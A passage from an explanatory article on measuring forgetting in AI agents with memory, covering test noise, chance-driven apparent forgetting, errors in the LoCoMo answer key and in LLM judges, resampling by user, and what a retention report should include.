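A shortage of old examples isn't the only cause of this drop. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) reports it even when the network trains on all the old data alongside the new. Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, found it in networks that learn by trial and error to balance a pole, also with full access to the earlier tasks. With each of the four learning methods they tried, the score dropped sharply after at least one change of task. The old material may have helped the score recover in these experiments, whereas in Palit and colleagues' experiment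 it recovered with training on the new facts alone.

A single test after an update can therefore mislead in two ways. If it falls in the dip, a temporary loss looks permanent, as it would have after the fourth pass in SEAGym. If it comes after the recovery, it misses the dip and any slower decline that follows. Pusch and colleagues' schedule is a sensible compromise. They tested every 15 steps for the first 30,000 steps of each task and every 250 steps after that. Both the lowest and the final score are worth reporting, although the lowest of many scores is low partly by chance.

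A dip matters if the agent is serving customers when it happens. If the shop trains a copy overnight and puts it into service only after testing, no customer uses the version from step 150. An agent that rewrites its own harness between two customers could serve the second one during a dip, so the shop should test every version before the next customer arrives. Over many nights of training, the slow loss inside the weights may also continue while the refund score looks steady. To check for this, the shop could take a copy of the current model every few weeks, retrain it briefly on some of the old refund cases and test it on the rest. If the copy recovers less each time, the model is losing the knowledge itself.

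## Checking whether a measured difference is real

The shop's refund score will vary from one test to the next even if the agent stays exactly the same. Suppose its true accuracy is always 70% and each test has 100 new questions. The standard error, the typical distance between a test score and the true accuracy, is then

√(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 100) = 0.046, or 4.6 points

Scores of 74% one month and 66% the next could easily come from an agent that has forgotten nothing.

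### How chance can look like forgetting

Some measures of forgetting turn these random errors into an apparent loss. One is Chaudhry and colleagues' best-minus-final forgetting. On average, the best of five scores lies 1.16 standard errors above the true accuracy, or 5.3 points in this case. The final score averages 70%, so the agent appears to have forgotten 5.3 points when it has lost nothing. The error grows with the number of earlier tests and shrinks with the number of questions:

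| Earlier scores | Apparent forgetting with 100 questions (points) | With 1,000 questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 2.2 |

Measuring forgetting from a task's best earlier score can also make older skills seem to fade. If an agent learns six tasks and is tested after each one on every task so far, the first task has five scores before the final one, while the fifth has only one. An agent that forgets nothing would appear to lose 5.3 points on the first task and none on the fifth. A researcher can avoid this by using half of the questions to find the best checkpoint and the other half to measure the drop since then. Backward transfer doesn't have this problem, because its starting checkpoint is fixed in advance.

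Counting only drops has a similar effect. If two scores each have a standard error of 4.6 points, their difference has a standard error of 6.5 points. A researcher who counts each drop and replaces each gain with zero will then measure an average "forgetting" of 2.6 points in an unchanged agent. Counting only gains produces a false improvement of the same size. PATH-Bench reports both averages, so readers can remove the error by subtracting one from the other.

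### Rerunning an unchanged agent

The figure of 4.6 points assumes new questions each time, but most retention tests repeat the same ones. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources of variation:

total variance = variance from the choice of questions + variance from rerunning the same questions

Suppose the shop's agent always gets 50 of the 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and gets each of the other 40 right half the time. Its average is still 70%, but repeated scores on these questions have a standard error of only 3.2 points, and the best of five scores is on average 3.7 points above that 70%. If the agent gave identical answers every time, the standard error and the excess would both be zero.

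Researchers therefore have to measure how much an unchanged agent's scores vary between runs, which is the test's noise floor. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents with 12 combinations of model, harness and settings, ten times each on the same 500 tasks. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always choose its most likely next word, did not remove the variation, and one agent's scores still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%.

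Scores on a single task can vary far more between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use office software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task in one run and 0.10 in another.

An agent with a memory store may vary more between runs than these coding agents, which kept their whole conversation in the context window. The harness may write different notes each time it processes the same history. Repeating the questions with one saved store misses that variation, so the researcher should also rebuild the store from the same history several times.

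Evaluators should calculate the noise floor with the same formula as the main result. If forgetting is the best of five earlier scores minus the final score, they can test an unchanged agent six times, treat the runs as six checkpoints, and calculate its "forgetting". They should repeat this several times and average the results, since a single result is noisy. If the unchanged agent "forgets" 4 points on average, a measured loss of 5 points is weak evidence of real forgetting.

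Reruns show whether a difference is stable on these questions, but not whether it would hold on others. To check the latter, Wang recommends comparing scores question by question, since a hard question is usually hard for both versions of an agent. As a rule of thumb, the difference between two models' scores on the same questions has about the same standard error as one score. With 100 questions and 70% accuracy, a drop would have to be about 9 points to be significant at the usual 5% level, compared with about 13 points if the two tests used different questions.

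Averaging over reruns makes even smaller differences detectable. For a coding test with 164 problems, Wang estimates that comparing results on the same questions and averaging many answers to each reduces the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

### Counting the answers that changed

A model can score 70% in both January and March even if it lost 15 correct answers and gained 15 new ones. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore measure forgetting and backward transfer separately. Forgetting is the share of all questions that went from right to wrong after further training, and backward transfer is the share that went from wrong to right.

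Some of these changes are lucky guesses, especially in multiple-choice tests. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among k options. With four options, there is one lucky guess for every three wrong answers. If a is the accuracy before training and b the accuracy after it, they estimate

forgetting by chance = (1 − a) ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − b)

and subtract this from the observed forgetting, with zero as the minimum. Backward transfer has the same correction.

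In the paper's example, accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on a test with four options. The estimated share of lucky guesses before training is 0.20 ÷ 3 = 6.7%. Multiplying this by the 30% error rate after training gives 2.0%, and subtracting that from the observed forgetting of 10% leaves 8%. The October 2025 version of the paper gives "about 6%", which does not follow from the formula. Observed forgetting is 10% only if no answer changed from wrong to right.

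The formula probably subtracts too little. It assumes that after a lucky guess, the model's second answer has a 30% chance of being wrong, the same as after any other answer. But lucky guesses happen on questions where the model can only guess. If it still has to guess the second time, it will be wrong 75% of the time. Chance would then account for 5% (0.067 × 0.75) instead of 2%.

The same problem affects a model that hasn't changed. If the model has 80% accuracy and makes new guesses on each run, 5% of its answers would go from right to wrong. The formula subtracts only 1.3%, leaving 3.7% of apparent forgetting. A real model may repeat its earlier guesses, in which case fewer answers change by chance. Rerunning the unchanged model shows how many chance changes to expect, and it also works for open questions, which have no fixed number of options.

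Comparing losses with gains is a simple test of whether a drop is real. If nothing has changed, an answer that differs between the two tests is as likely to have gone from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Suppose an agent falls from 80 to 70 correct answers by losing 15 and gaining 5. If the questions are independent, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 4% of the time.

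Some measured losses come only from the format of the answer. Harmon and colleagues found that some models trained on code put their answers inside a program, or gave a number where the test expected a letter. The study's scoring software therefore counted some correct answers as forgotten.

### Errors in the answer key and the judge

LoCoMo, a widely used set of long conversations, shows how much scoring can matter. penfieldlabs checked the 1,540 questions that most researchers use and found 99 wrong reference answers (6.4%). One identifies a car as a Ferrari 488 GTB, although the conversation includes only a photo of a red sports car and the words "this beauty". Another gives a Sunday as the date of "last Saturday". In 24 cases, the answer key attributes a statement to the wrong speaker.

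The audit also tested GPT-4o-mini, the model that usually judges LoCoMo answers, with a deliberately wrong answer to every question. It rejected about 89% of answers with a specific error, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted 62.81% of vague answers that were on topic but had none of the required details. The judge's instructions may explain why. *Cognis* (2026) prints a version, adapted from the one used for Mem0, that counts an answer as correct "as long as it touches on the same topic as the gold answer".

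Penfield, which did the audit, has a commercial interest in the result. It makes a memory product for AI assistants that competes with systems that advertise their LoCoMo scores, and it has proposed its own replacement for the benchmark. However, it published all 99 errors and the test scripts, so others can check them.

Independent evidence supports the finding about the answer key. For *LazyMem* (2026), three experts reviewed 314 LoCoMo questions and found 19 wrong reference answers, or 6.1%. *Mnemosyne* (2025) reported faulty reference answers before the audit.

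The evidence about the judge is more mixed. In *REMem* (2026), a judge agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 LoCoMo answers, but it accepted five (17%) of the 29 answers that the reviewers considered wrong. *EverMemOS* (2026) reports over 98% accuracy for GPT-4o-mini as a judge, based on 50 questions from LoCoMo and LongMemEval. Both results come from ordinary answers, while the audit used deliberately vague ones, so they don't contradict it. High agreement can also be misleading, because a judge that accepts every answer agrees with the reviewers 90% of the time if 90% of the answers are right.

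A judge can also be too strict. *LazyMem* used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge with LoCoMo's official instructions, and experts checked all 3,768 of its verdicts on LoCoMo. They found 294 errors, 293 of which were rejections of correct answers. The errors affected some systems more than others, so correcting them reversed the order of two systems. The memory system NanoMemory rose from 68% to 72%, while plain retrieval of 50 messages rose from 66% to 74%.

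### Testing a judge with known wrong answers

To test its own judge, the shop should give it answers whose correctness is already known. For the broken lamp, where the shop first agreed to refund 60 euros and now owes 30, the test could include:

| Answer | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| "You will get 30 euros back." | Right |
| "We still owe you thirty euros for the lamp." | Right |
| "We agreed to a refund for your lamp." | Wrong (vague) |
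| "We owe you 35 euros." | Wrong (false detail) |
| "We owe you 60 euros." | Wrong (outdated) |
| "We owe you 45 euros for the chair." | Wrong (another customer's refund) |

People should check these labels, and the judge should receive the answers mixed with ordinary ones. The shop then calculates how often the judge accepts each kind of answer. Penfield's *Proposal* for a new benchmark requires a judge to reject more than 95% of deliberately wrong answers.

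Vague answers matter especially for retention, because an agent that has lost a detail may still remember the topic. Suppose the shop's agent is truly right 80% of the time just after learning and 50% of the time 40 sessions later. The judge accepts 95% of right answers. The table shows the scores it would give in two cases:

| | Just after learning (%) | After 40 sessions (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
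| True accuracy | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Judge accepts 20% of wrong answers at both times | 80 | 57.5 | 22.5 |
| Judge accepts 20% of wrong answers at first, then 63% as they become vague | 80 | 79 | 1 |

In the last case, the judge hides almost all of the forgetting.

If the judge's error rates are known, the shop can correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates these rates from a set of answers with known labels. With r as the share of right answers that the judge accepts and f as the share of wrong answers that it accepts, the correction is

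true accuracy = (judged score − f) ÷ (r − f)

For a judged score of 57.5%, this gives (0.575 − 0.20) ÷ (0.95 − 0.20) = 50%. The rates must be measured on answers like the ones being scored. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that a judge makes the same errors with every model. A retention test also needs separate rates for early and late answers, because using f = 20% in the last row of the table would give 79% instead of 50%.

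A cheaper check is to rescore the same answers with a second judge. *EvalMem* (2026) rescored seven memory systems on LoCoMo with GPT-4o, which changed the average score by at most 0.6 points and left the ranking the same. The choice of judge mattered more in *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026), which compared memory systems on invented users with up to nine weeks of history. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed on 87.9% of 8,985 answers, but DeepSeek was much stricter. With Claude as the judge, Spencer's own memory system scored 93.2% at week nine, ahead of the 88.9% scored by a model that read the whole history. With DeepSeek as the judge, Spencer's system fell behind that model, scoring 80.2% to its 84.0%.

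Spencer also found, with both judges, that a memory of limited size did better than a graph of linked facts after three weeks and worse after nine. A difference that appears with both judges is more convincing, although both could make the same mistake.

### Why a thousand questions may come from ten conversations

Even with a perfect judge, a large number of questions can make a result look more precise than it is. Questions about the same customer are not independent, because one bad rewrite of the customer's notes can remove five facts at once. The five resulting failures are evidence of only one accident.

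Statisticians estimate how many independent questions a sample is worth with the formula

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where N is the number of questions, m the number per user, and ρ how similar results are within a user, from 0 (no more than between users) to 1 (identical). MemTrace drew its 835 items from 20 users, or about 42 each. If ρ were only 0.1, they would be worth about 165 independent questions. More questions per user would help little, since with this ρ, 20 users can never be worth more than 200.

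LoCoMo's 1,540 questions come from ten conversations, so they would count as about 94 independent questions. The 314 questions in *LazyMem*'s test come from two conversations and would count as about 19. Developers have also often seen the conversations beforehand. *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (2026) states that all ten were visible during development, so its LoCoMo results don't show how well the method would work on new conversations.

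Resampling whole users accounts for this dependence without estimating ρ. With 20 users, the researcher draws a sample of 20 at random with replacement, calculates the retention score using every question for each user drawn, and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the scores form the confidence interval. To compare two agents, the researcher calculates the difference between their scores for each sample, using the same users for both.

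Resampling should draw whole task sequences, each with all its probes and reruns. Running one sequence five times shows how much the agent varies between runs, but the five runs still count as one sequence. Sequences that share a customer or a set of probes should also be drawn together.

Each draw of 20 contains only about 13 different users on average, and with very few users the intervals tend to be too narrow. In that case, publishing each user's result is more informative. Spencer's week-nine comparison had 108 questions, each answered three times, but only six users. Treating all 324 answers as independent gave a p-value of 0.039. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two systems were equally good. Treating users as the units raised it to 0.063, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Five of the six users favored Spencer's system.

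The smallest possible p-value in that test with six users is 2 ÷ 2⁶ = 0.031, which requires one agent to do better for all six. With five users, the smallest is 0.063, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. With 20 users, the p-value can fall below 0.05 even if the better agent does worse for some of them. If the researcher looks only at which agent did better for each user, the same agent has to do better for at least 15 of the 20.

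### What a retention report should include

The LoCoMo auditors ask researchers to disclose how a system stores information, which models and prompts it uses, and how much its scores vary between runs. For a claim about retention, readers also need to know what happened between learning and testing. A report should state:

- the lag and its unit, what the agent did in between, and whether it could write to memory during the probes
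- the model version, the harness settings, and everything the agent could read when it answered
- the score just after learning, the final score, and the scores with no memory and with the full history, all on the same questions
- how many answers went from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right
- the number of reruns, whether each one rebuilt the memory store, and how much an unchanged agent appears to forget
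- who checked the answer key, which judge and instructions scored the answers, and how often the judge accepted right answers and each kind of wrong one
- the number of separate users or sequences, and a confidence interval from resampling them whole
- whether the developers had used the same conversations or tasks while building the system
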